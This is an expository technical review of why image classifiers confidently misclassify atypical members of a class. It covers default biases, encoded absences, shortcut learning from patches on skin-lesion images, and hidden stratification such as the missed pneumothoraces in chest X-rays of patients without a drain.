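The optimal constant solution is cautious only if no class dominates the training data. Suppose 2% of the patients in a screening dataset have a disease. A classifier that reverts to the class frequencies will give a patient without the expected signs a 98% probability of being healthy, even if that patient resembles a healthy person no more than a sick one. In a two-class model like the one for cyclists, this default corresponds to a bias of about 3.9 in favour of "healthy", instead of 0.5.

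*Exactness at Inference* argues that a regression model that reverts to a constant can be more dangerous than one that makes absurd predictions, because people are less likely to question a plausible, middling value. A classifier's confident but wrong "healthy" is at least as easy to overlook when nearly everyone in the population is healthy.

The default class does not have to be the most common one. In the simplified theory of Kang and colleagues, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. The bias reflects the class frequencies only if those examples are representative of the whole training set. An engineer can estimate a model's default by setting its late activations to zero, as the researchers did, instead of inferring it from the class counts.

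The default also depends on the loss, so it can be designed. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class earns an average of −3.5, so abstaining is the best choice when the network gets no information from the input. This network abstained more often as photographs became noisier, while a standard classifier with the same rewards almost never abstained. The design would help with the cyclist whose bicycle is hidden, but probably not when the leg is visible, because the output then moves towards "pedestrian" and away from the default.

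### Features that resemble another class

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) looked for such partial resemblances inside a vision transformer trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. The entries most active for one class, its core features, hardly overlapped with those of other classes, except between related classes such as breeds of cat.

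They then tested pictures of plants from outside the 1,000 classes. Those the transformer labelled "plant pot" activated the core features of that class and almost none of the core features of "rosehip". Across all the classes, novel images activated the core features of the class they were assigned, but more weakly than real members of that class did. The hidden cyclist with a visible leg shows the same pattern, with a $b$ of 0.6 compared with 1 for a typical pedestrian.

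Dietterich and Guyer found that in the novel images with the highest winning logits, positive presence features contributed more than they did in an average known image of the winning class. Activations can therefore fall overall while some individual inputs still match the wrong class very well.

Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how often networks answer confidently on unfamiliar data because its activations overlap with those of familiar inputs. They distinguished this from extrapolation, in which an input lies far from all the training data but on the confident side of a boundary. Overlap explained more of the failures than extrapolation did. Networks pretrained on other data showed less overlap, which suggests that a network with a wider range of features can separate inputs it would otherwise confuse.

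### The attenuation hypothesis

A network may detect a useful feature but make little use of it. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) call this attenuation. It happens when the last layer multiplies a feature by a weight near zero, so the feature contributes almost nothing to a class's logit. They argue that attenuation helps to separate the known classes but discards information that could help detect an unknown input.

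Suppose the cyclist model also has a helmet feature $h$, with a weight of 0.2 for "cyclist" and zero for "pedestrian". The weight is small because the bicycle feature left little training error for the helmet feature to reduce. A clearly visible helmet, $h = 1$, raises the hidden cyclist's logit from 1 to 1.2, but the model still outputs "pedestrian", at 57%. The network detects good evidence for the right class but gives it too little weight to change the label.

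A feature with a small weight can still have a large influence if its activation is large enough, and Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that an unknown input can produce such an activation. If an unfamiliar object drove $h$ to 25, the model would output "cyclist" with 99% confidence even with no bicycle in the picture.

Their main illustration uses one ImageNet class and a large pretrained network. The average logit was 8.959 for 40 known images and 8.143 for the most confidently misclassified unknown images, too close to separate the groups well. The researchers then compared each image's features with the class average, both before and after multiplication by the weights, and scaled the result by the logit. The average scores were 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones. The comparison deliberately uses the hardest unknown images, so it does not measure how often attenuation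 keeps a novel object from being detected.

Results were more mixed when the researchers removed parts of the method. They scored each version on a combined measure of classifying known images correctly and rejecting unknown ones, where 1 is perfect. With ResNet-50, an older image network, and a set of unknown images screened to exclude ImageNet classes, weighted features alone scored 0.365, unweighted features alone 0.681, and the complete method 0.699. With Hiera-H, a newer and larger network, the scores were 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812. The information lost through weighting mattered a great deal for ResNet-50 but very little for Hiera-H.

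Rabinowitz and colleagues also dispute that unknown inputs reliably produce smaller activations. Some earlier studies found this, but PostMax, a leading detection method, relies on the opposite, and typical activation size also varies among known classes. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the length of the activation vector can violate the assumptions of detection methods based on it. Activations therefore tend to be smaller for unknown inputs, but the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on the network.

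### Does this apply to unusual members of known classes?

Dietterich and Guyer mainly tested objects from classes the network had never learned, and Kang and colleagues mainly tested data that differed from the training set as a whole. Applying their findings to an unusual cyclist in an otherwise ordinary photograph is therefore an inference. The arithmetic of the last layer supports this inference, because a logit depends on the activations regardless of why a feature is missing. But an unusual cyclist usually has more of the features the network learned, such as the human figure, than a novel object does, and these may be enough for the network to classify the image correctly.

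Some parts of these experiments come closer to testing members of a known class that lack its distinguishing pattern. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred objects from the known classes, the correct logit fell on average, and the objects became hard to distinguish from novel ones. However, the blurring removed nearly all of the object's detail, not just the distinguishing pattern. Two of the image datasets that Kang and colleagues used have the same classes in training and testing but different subclasses, as if a model trained on some breeds of dog had to recognize others. Outputs moved towards the constant there too. These results are averages over whole datasets, so they could hide a minority of confident errors.

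Their test on Amazon reviews is harder to interpret. To increase the difference from the training data, the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Errors tend to have lower confidence anyway, so this selection would bring the average output closer to the constant even if the new reviews were no more unusual than the old ones.

Classifiers are well known to be less confident, on average, when they are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found this in vision, language and speech models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) found that misclassified examples also had significantly shorter output vectors than correctly classified ones, even though the loss did not directly reward longer vectors, because the networks were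 trained to match the direction of a word's numerical representation. On MNIST, *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports higher average logits for correctly classified digits than for any other group tested, and suggests that the other groups' logits are low because the network did not detect the patterns it had learned.

None of the three studies separates inputs with a missing pattern from other errors, and all three report tendencies with exceptions. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) argues that atypical training examples with ambiguous content can make a network overconfident, even when the training method holds the size of the logits constant. Its method therefore treats typical and atypical examples differently during training.

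The most specific evidence about known classes comes from *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), which examined minority groups in CelebA, the celebrity photographs used earlier to test hair-colour classifiers. Activations just before the final layer were more sensitive to the difference between these groups and the rest of the data than intermediate-layer activations were. When only a few examples were available for retraining, new classifiers attached to the intermediate layers also consistently outperformed a retrained final layer. For these groups, at least, the classifier fails partly because its last layers discard or distort evidence that earlier layers still contain.

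## Classes recognised by the absence of a feature

Some classes have no distinguishing pattern. A chest X-ray is "normal" if it shows no disease, a mole is "benign" if it shows no cancer, and a stretch of road is "background" if it contains no vehicle or person. A classifier can learn such a class by learning the features of the other classes and choosing this one when it finds none of them. The cyclist behind the van had no visible bicycle or legs, which was unusual for both classes, and the model defaulted to one of them with only 62% confidence. By contrast, an X-ray without signs of disease looks like most healthy X-rays, so a model can label it "normal" with high confidence even when the patient is ill.

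### A detector with one feature

Suppose a model has a single feature, $a$, which is 1 when an X-ray shows the sign of a disease and 0 when it doesn't. The "disease" logit minus the "normal" logit is $7a - 4$.

| Patient | $a$ | $7a - 4$ | Probability of disease | Probability of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with the sign | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Diseased, without the sign | 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
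| Healthy | 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

An engineer who wants to miss fewer diseased patients would normally lower the probability threshold at which the model reports disease. A threshold of 10% catches a patient with a faint sign ($a = 0.3$), whose probability of disease is 13%. But lowering the threshold can't work for the patient in the second row, who has the same features as the healthy patient in the third. Any threshold low enough to flag one of them flags both, along with every other healthy patient.

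Even a well-trained model can produce the 98%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the sign appears in 83 of them and in 4 of the 900 healthy patients. A model fitted to this group learns almost exactly $7a - 4$. Of the 913 patients without the sign, 896 are healthy, so "98% normal" is right on average, but the model still misses 17 of the 100 people who are ill. Adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies would change nothing, because they already match. Detecting those 17 people requires a second feature.

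Real networks have many features, so a diseased patient without the main sign rarely looks exactly like a healthy one. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained a network on chest X-rays that showed either no disease or some of three common diseases, then tested it on X-rays that showed only other diseases. The AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image as more likely to be diseased than a random healthy one, was 0.968 for the three familiar diseases and 0.937 for the unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.957 for a network trained on all the diseases. Chance is 0.5.

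Shi and colleagues conclude that such models tend to label unfamiliar diseases "no disease". The drop is real but small, and an AUROC of 0.937 is far above chance, so the network must have responded to some abnormality in most of these images. AUROC also measures ranking, so it doesn't show how many patients the model would label disease-free at a fixed threshold. These images showed diseases absent from the training data, whereas the patient in the second row has a disease the model was trained on.

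The same experiment gives some reason to look for the missing second feature earlier in the network. The researchers trained another classifier to detect the unfamiliar diseases, using a small set of labelled examples. It reached an average AUROC of 0.873 with the activations just before the final layer and 0.860 with the final outputs. They suggest that the final layer discards information about diseases it doesn't need to identify, though the small difference between these scores suggests it doesn't discard much.

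"Background" is the equivalent class for an object detector, a program that finds objects in a picture. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam et al., 2022) identified five ways a detector can miss an object, each due to a particular component failing. These differed significantly between standard test datasets and robotics datasets. A missed object is therefore weak evidence about which component failed.

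### How a network encodes an absence

In the one-feature detector, the score for "normal" goes up because something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a unit $j$ encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation:

$$f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0])$$

Here $f_j$ is the activation, $x$ is the rest of the input, and $C$ indicates whether the concept is present. A concept can be any family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts. The definition is an idealisation, since removing a snout from a photograph requires putting something else in its place.

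To build such a unit, a network needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation that keeps the new unit active when the concept is missing. This source can be the bias, an average over the previous layer, or another feature that is present. In the detector above, we can fix the "disease" logit at zero and write the "normal" logit as $4 - 7a$, where −7 is the negative weight and the bias of 4 is the positive source. Hesse and colleagues also found this construction in a tiny network that had learned by itself to recognise images without a green pixel.

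Using a feature instead of a bias changes the result for blank or irrelevant images. If we replace the bias with a feature $t$ that is 1 when lung tissue is visible, the "normal" logit becomes $4t - 7a$. A blank image then scores zero for both classes, so its probability of "normal" is 50%, down from 98% with the bias. The change doesn't help the diseased patient without the sign, because that X-ray also shows lung tissue.

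Some designs set the signs of these weights in advance. ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with learned example patterns, called prototypes. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes each prototype as having a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others, so a class scores higher when other classes' patterns are absent. PIP-Net, a related model, allows only positive weights, and *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) compares it to a scoring sheet on which prototypes can only add evidence for a class.

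Banning negative weights does not stop a classifier from relying on absence. Let the "disease" logit be $7a$ and the "normal" logit $4t$. Neither logit has a negative weight or encodes an absence. But $t = 1$ for any image with visible lung tissue, so the difference between the logits is still $7a - 4$, and the diseased patient without the sign is still "98% normal". The label depends on this difference, so looking for encoded absences in single units will miss some classifiers that fail in this way.

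The ban can also make the "normal" class harder to explain. *PIPNet3D* (2024) applied the idea to brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and people with normal cognition. The prototypes scored 0.87 for coherence of location in the Alzheimer's class but only 0.54 in the normal class. The paper tentatively attributes this gap to training that required the model to find positive evidence for every class, including one that represents the absence of abnormalities.

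### Patches that suppress a unit

Hesse and colleagues tested whether large image networks encode absences by pasting small patches into photographs. They studied the channels in the last layer before the classifier. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. For each channel, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner. The patches were either random or the ones that had activated that channel most or least across the whole image collection. The table gives the average activation afterwards for two convolutional networks (VGG19 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

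| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

A random patch damages the corner of the picture just as much, so damage can't explain the much larger drop in the last column. The transformer figures are weaker evidence. The transformer's main classification unit hardly responded to local patches, so the researchers instead recorded the lowest activation anywhere in the image, a measure biased towards finding suppression.

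Compared with random patches, the least activating ones had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. Some effect was likely because the researchers picked these patches for their low activations. The size of the effect is more informative. In ResNet-50, it was large in the first and last of the four blocks of layers and much smaller in the middle two.

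Suppression is also more than a lack of response. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas labels a unit "not X" when the regions where it is active don't overlap with X. Patches selected this way barely lowered VGG19's activation relative to random patches, from 2.53 to 2.51.

A lower activation in one channel need not change the label, so Hesse and colleagues also tested labels. For every validation image that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they found the channel that mattered most for the answer and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the border. The label changed in 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the label changed in 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Lowering activations alone therefore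 changed some labels, but most of the 84% depended on the new evidence.

### When absence is good evidence

The absence of a feature can help distinguish similar dog breeds. Hesse and colleagues looked at which patches most and least activated the channels important for a given breed. Channels that responded to features of one breed often encoded the absence of features from a close relative, as with the Border Collie and the Leonberger. These examples are illustrative only, since the researchers chose three clear patches from each set of eight, and the full sets were more mixed.

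They suggest that this can make a classifier more robust, for instance when something partly hides a Border Collie's snout. Suppose the logit difference between Border Collie and Leonberger is $6c - 6g$, where $c$ measures Collie features and $g$ measures Leonberger features. The classifier then gives a half-hidden Collie with $c = 0.3$ an 86% probability of being a Border Collie if no Leonberger features are visible ($g = 0$), but only 50% if $g$ is also 0.3. The risk is that a Leonberger that looks a little like a Collie, with $c = 0.3$ and its own features hidden, also gets 86% for "Border Collie".

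The absence of a rival class's feature is good evidence when the rival almost always shows that feature and the feature would have been visible in the picture. It works best alongside positive evidence for the chosen class, which is available for the Collie but usually not for "normal". A wrong "normal" is also more harmful than a confusion between two dog breeds, because it can end a medical investigation.

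A similar mechanism may help a language model decline to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises an entity, including some that indicate an unfamiliar athlete or film, using sparse autoencoders. Steering the model along these directions could make it refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about ones it didn't. Failing to recognise an entity makes the language model cautious, unlike the X-ray detector, which gives a confident all-clear when it recognises nothing.

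### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Absence is much weaker evidence when the missing feature has nothing to do with the class. The best-studied example comes from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin-lesion images. Some of its benign images show large coloured patches next to the lesion, which *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces to a study of moles in children. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. Malignant images make up 11% of that sample, and 20% of the images in it without patches.

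Hesse and colleagues built a training set of 1,168 images, half benign and half malignant, and added a coloured patch to every benign image and to no malignant one. The model correctly classified 99% of new images when only the benign ones had patches. When no images had patches, it correctly classified 4% of benign images and 99% of malignant ones.

The model recognised "malignant" by the absence of a patch. It labelled nearly every image without one as malignant, so its 99% accuracy on malignant cases does not show that it could detect cancer. The patch had become the distinguishing pattern of "benign", and the model misclassified 96% of the benign images that lacked one. When the researchers put patches on the malignant images instead, it classified none of them correctly.

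### Penalties on presence and on absence

The usual remedy penalises the model during training for using the patch. Let $R_k$ be the average size of the patch pixels' contributions to the logit of class $k$, as read from a relevance map. The standard version, which Hesse and colleagues call presence debiasing, adds a penalty for the true class only. In the training set only benign images have patches, so the penalty is

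$$2\lambda R_{\text{benign}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Their own version, presence+absence debiasing, also covers the other class (a non-target attribution, in their terms):

$$\lambda\,(R_{\text{benign}} + R_{\text{malignant}})$$

A hypothetical model shows how the first penalty can fail. Let $q$ be 1 when a patch is present and 0 otherwise, and let the logits be $3q$ for "benign" and $3 - 3q$ for "malignant". The model assigns 95% probability to "benign" when an image has a patch and 95% to "malignant" when it doesn't. The first penalty pushes the patch's weight in the benign logit to zero. If the malignant logit then becomes $3 - 6q$, the patch counts twice as much against "malignant" as before, and every probability stays the same.

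The trained models only partly made this substitution. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on every benign image, no penalty | 4 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| With presence debiasing | 66 | 88 | 96 | 17 |
| With presence+absence debiasing | 74 | 88 | 91 | 43 |
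| No patches in training | 84 | 77 | – | – |

On the unbiased set, where no image has a patch, average accuracy rose from 51% to 77% with the first penalty and 81% with the second. The model trained without patches also scored 81%. The penalty results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ by performance on unbiased data, which someone with only a biased archive would not have. On the inverted set, where only malignant images have patches, average accuracy was 2% without a penalty, 41% with the first and 59% with the second.

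Testing on patch-free images can hide the problem completely. In a second experiment, only half of the training images carried the bias, and accuracy on the unbiased set was 82% with no penalty and 83% with either one. On the inverted set, accuracy was 41% with no penalty, 46% with the first and 64% with the second. The second penalty helped less in a vision transformer trained on the fully biased data, raising accuracy on the inverted set from 56% to 60%. It also roughly doubled the amount of computation, which grows with the number of classes.

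### Cancers with a patch beside them

Even the best of these models correctly classified only 43% of malignant images with patches, compared with 88% of those without. Hesse and colleagues' claim that their strategy successfully removes the bias fits the unbiased average much better than it fits malignant images with patches.

Part of the shortcut may have survived, because both penalties act only on the training images with patches. All of those images are benign, so the penalties were never applied to a cancer with a patch beside it. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows that a penalty of this kind can make a model insensitive to a feature at every training example while leaving it sensitive elsewhere, unless training also keeps the whole function very smooth.

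The patch may also have confused the model because it was unfamiliar on a malignant image. Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network on the real archive, and pasting patches onto malignant images cut the share of cancers it detected from 88.6% to 19.1%. They then replaced every patch in the training images with generated skin and trained a new network. It had never seen a patch beside a benign mole, yet pasted patches still cut its detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%. Filling the same areas with generated skin had little effect, so the patches weren't covering important parts of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues used different networks and test images, but the result casts doubt on whether a learned reliance on absence explains the whole gap between 43% and 88%. Testing the model trained without patches on malignant images that have them would help settle this.

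In the real archive, classifying benign images depends less on the patch, because about half of them never had one and the network has to learn other features for those. Removing the patches lowered the original network's accuracy on these benign images from 99.9% to 78.8%.

Heo and colleagues compared seven ways of training a smaller network to ignore the patches in the real archive. One was the penalty introduced in *Interpretations are useful* (2019), and others varied the pixels inside the patch and trained the network to give the same answer regardless. With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 55.9% of benign images without a patch and 79.6% of cancers. All seven methods raised accuracy on these benign images, to between 62.3% and 72.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers, to between 62.2% and 71.7%. The ordinary network had probably identified some cancers by treating a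 missing patch as a sign of cancer.

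## Measured error rates on atypical members of a class

A classifier can confidently label a diseased patient's X-ray "normal" when it lacks the usual sign, as the one-feature detector did in theory. To measure how often real classifiers make this error, researchers have to test them on such patients separately, because a classifier can make it often and still score well on the whole test set.

Suppose 90% of sick patients show the usual sign, and a classifier catches 95% of them. The other 10% lack the sign, and it catches 40% of those. Its sensitivity, the share of all sick patients that it catches, is

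$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.895$$

Out of 1,000 sick patients, the classifier misses 45 of the 900 who show the sign and 60 of the 100 who don't, so a tenth of the patients account for more than half of the misses. An engineer who sees only the overall detection rate of 89.5% can't tell this classifier from one that catches 89.5% of both groups. That rate also holds only for this mix of patients. At a hospital where half of the sick patients lack the sign, the same classifier would catch 67.5%.

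*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate tests on relevant subsets of the data. These tests are possible only if the dataset records which images belong to each subset. The paper describes the subset results as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices.

### Hidden stratification

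Medical researchers usually call this problem hidden stratification, after *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. If nobody has labelled the kinds separately, a model can fail on one of them without anyone noticing.

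Researchers have compared three ways of finding atypical subgroups of a class in test data. In schema completion, experts draw up a more detailed list of labels in advance and apply it to every image, which is slow and can't reveal a subgroup they left out. In error auditing, a person looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. This takes less work, but a rare subgroup may appear too seldom for the person to notice it. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups images by their activations in the network, and a person inspects the groups with the most errors.

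The researchers trained a network only on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in which each class is also divided into five labeled kinds of object. They then scored the network on each kind. Accuracy on the worst kinds was more than 30 percentage points below the accuracy for their class. When the researchers shuffled the finer labels within each class, the variance between groups shrank by an average of 66%, so chance doesn't explain most of the spread.

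They then removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. This fits the earlier account of why classifiers learn rare forms of a class poorly, but they don't always do worse on rarer forms. In MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images but had an AUROC of 0.98, while degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% and had an AUROC of 0.76. Metal is very bright on an X-ray, whereas joint wear is faint. The labels were also worse for joint disease, since the original radiologists had marked only 60% of those images as abnormal, compared with 85% of those with metal.

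### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

The best-known result in the paper concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking between the lung and the chest wall. The researchers used a standard network trained on CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. He then labelled the test set's pneumothorax cases by whether a drain was present.

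The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold that correctly cleared half of the X-rays without pneumothorax, the network caught 99% of the drained cases and 85% of the undrained ones. Among the patients it flagged, 40% of those without a drain were false alarms, compared with 10% of those with one.

Automatic clustering would have pointed to the same subgroup. When the researchers clustered the pneumothorax images by the classifier's activations, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Clustering did not help on MURA, where the clusters contained similar shares of metal implants and of joint disease.

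Because the drain is a treatment, a network that looks for it tends to miss untreated patients. But a program that detects pneumothorax is most useful for these patients, before anyone has diagnosed them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while treated patients are at almost no risk from it. They warn that a regulator could approve such a model on its overall score, because the test images seem to represent patients with the disease.

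In the invented example, 10% of the sick patients lacked the sign. If the sign were a drain and a hospital used the classifier only on undiagnosed patients, almost none of them would have a drain, so sensitivity would be close to 40%.

The network's dependence on drains may not explain the whole gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that radiologists commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces, so a model that ignored drains might still do worse on undrained patients. Separating the two explanations requires comparing drained and undrained pneumothoraces of similar size.

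### Has the gap narrowed?

The network in that study is now an old design. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight larger pretrained models, six of them trained on medical images including chest X-rays. They used 4,758 X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. For each model, they first trained only a simple classifier on its frozen features, then fine-tuned the whole network. They also trained a ninth network, SegFormer, from scratch.

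The smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces by volume consisted of 457 with a chest tube and 138 without. The table gives the percentage of these small pneumothoraces that each model detected, as the median of five test rounds.

| Model | Frozen, tube | Frozen, no tube | Fine-tuned, tube | Fine-tuned, no tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | 97 | 50 | 96 | 72 |
| Ark+ | 94 | 48 | 92 | 59 |
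| MedSigLIP | 96 | 50 | 96 | 47 |
| RAD-DINO | 94 | 52 | 94 | 38 |
| CheXagent | 93 | 52 | 93 | 45 |
| BiomedCLIP | 84 | 50 | 86 | 47 |
| SigLIP2 (general images) | 87 | 44 | 94 | 38 |
| DINOv2 (general images) | 84 | 58 | 84 | 50 |
| SegFormer (trained from scratch) | – | – | 91 | 46 |

Every model was far worse at detecting pneumothoraces in patients without a chest tube. Fine-tuning significantly helped only MedImageInsight and Ark+. CheXagent missed about half of the small pneumothoraces without a tube, even though its pretraining data included this dataset.

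After fine-tuning, CheXagent and MedImageInsight had almost the same AUROC on the full test data (0.958 and 0.959), but they detected 45% and 72% of the small tube-free cases, respectively. The difference between the two detection rates is uncertain. Each test round contained only about 28 such images, so a single image changes the result by nearly four percentage points, and the models' 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The difference between cases with and without a tube is much more certain, because those intervals do not overlap for any model.

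The frozen models probably do better than random guessing on patients without a tube, although Li and colleagues describe these results as no better than random. Catching half of the sick patients amounts to guessing only if the model also flags half of the healthy ones, which is unlikely given the high overall AUROCs.

Their study also provides some evidence on whether tube-free cases are harder. The researchers trained the same models to outline the collapsed area and scored each outline by its overlap with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The outlines of small pneumothoraces were poor throughout, but every fine-tuned model did slightly better on those without a tube. SegFormer scored 0.31 without a tube and 0.25 with one. If the tube-free cases were much fainter, their outlines should have been worse. The comparison is imperfect because the outlining models were trained only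 on patients with a pneumothorax and never had to detect whether one was present. Still, it suggests that difficulty explains only part of the gap in the table.

Models that match images with text show a similar pattern. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them without further training, by comparing how well each X-ray matched a phrase naming the disease and a phrase for "no findings". The models were scored on precision and recall, adjusted for how common the disease was, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUROC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset (chance is 0.5), so its score had little room to fall when drains were absent.

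In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the frozen image network of one of those six models. On the CXR-14 test images, the AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of only 0.028. This doesn't show that the gap of 0.17 found in 2020 has closed, because the test groups divided the patients *without* pneumothorax by drain as well. Within each group, either every image has a drain or none does, so drains can't help a model rank patients with pneumothorax above those without. A model could therefore depend heavily on drains and show no gap by this measure.

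The strongest counter-example comes from Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021). In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, they tested a commercial system trained to recognise 124 findings on chest X-rays, including chest drains. Its AUROC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 across 2,557 examinations and 0.986 among patients without a drain. They suggest that the detailed labels explain why performance did not fall in patients without a drain. The largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who were lying down or half sitting, the only subgroup tested that had no label of its own in training. They add that a pneumothorax is also harder to see in that position.

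This study also calculated AUROC within the undrained group, but the objection to the MedCLIP figure is weaker here. An AUROC of 0.986 among patients without a drain means that the system could recognise the disease without one. The system could still give undrained patients lower scores overall, so its sensitivity at a single threshold may be lower for them than for drained patients. The test included only 65 ordinary pneumothoraces without a drain, and the images came from the same population as the training data. The system's manufacturer funded the work and employed most of the authors, though Oakden-Rayner was a co-author and declared no competing interests.

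On this evidence, the gap has not clearly narrowed with larger pretrained models. The figures from 2020 and 2025 can't be compared directly, because one study reports ranking across pneumothoraces of all sizes and the other reports sensitivity for the smallest. But the gap is still large in a model that detects 93% of small pneumothoraces with a chest drain and 45% of those without one. The one system that avoided this gap had learned to detect the drain as a separate finding.

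### Labels added afterwards

Most of these measurements depend on drain labels that were added later and contain errors. CXR-14 was released without drain labels. Non-expert human annotators later labelled the drains in its pneumothorax cases, but for patients without pneumothorax, both Sourget's and Pedersen's groups relied on a network trained to detect drains. Pedersen and colleagues singled out five images from their manual checks, and three of them showed drains despite the label "no drain".

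*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which still uses the drain to test remedies for shortcuts, had to label part of its data in the same way. Its drain detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of 60 images. To limit labeling errors, the researchers kept only the X-rays with the most extreme detector scores. This probably left fewer mislabeled X-rays in each group, but it also removed patients whose drains are hard to see.

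Errors in recording which patients have drains can make the measured gap between groups too small or too large. If some patients with pneumothorax in the "no drain" group actually have drains, the group looks easier to classify than it is. If some of the group's healthy patients have drains, a model that relies on drains raises more false alarms there, and the group looks harder.

The sizes of the two groups are uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set had a chest drain. If they compared both groups with the same healthy images, the overall AUROC must be the average of the two groups' scores, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, weighted by group size. With 80% drained, that average would be 0.91, but they report 0.87. In the official CXR-14 test set, Pedersen and colleagues count 1,692 drained cases out of 2,665, or 63%, which would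 give 0.88. The gap between the two groups' scores remains, but undrained cases may be a larger share of the total than the original paper reported.

Nobody has labeled most subgroups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always follow the categories a hospital records, such as age and sex. The radiologist found the drain problem by looking at errors, and he could have missed a less visible pattern.

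### When the missing sign is part of the disease

Engineers can reasonably try to make a classifier ignore a chest drain, but pigment is real evidence of melanoma. Some melanomas, called amelanotic, have little or no pigment and may look like a harmless pink spot. The classifier needs to learn enough other signs to recognise these while still using pigment to recognise the others.

A radiologist can look for the edge of a collapsed lung whether or not there is a drain, but neither a dermatologist nor a classifier can use pigment to recognize an unpigmented melanoma. A low score on these lesions therefore doesn't show that the model learned the wrong feature. Judging that requires comparing the model with dermatologists on the same images.

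*The Development of a Skin Cancer Classification System for Pigmented Skin Lesions* compared a neural network with dermatologists on lesions that have the distinguishing sign, pigment. The researchers collected 5,846 photographs from 3,551 patients and tested the network on one photograph from each of 666 patients. It chose the correct diagnosis out of six in 86.2% of cases, compared with 79.5% for ten board-certified dermatologists and 75.1% for ten trainees. When classifying lesions as benign or malignant, it correctly identified 83.3% of the malignant ones. Because every lesion in the training and test data was pigmented, these results don't show whether the network would outperform dermatologists on melanomas without pigment.

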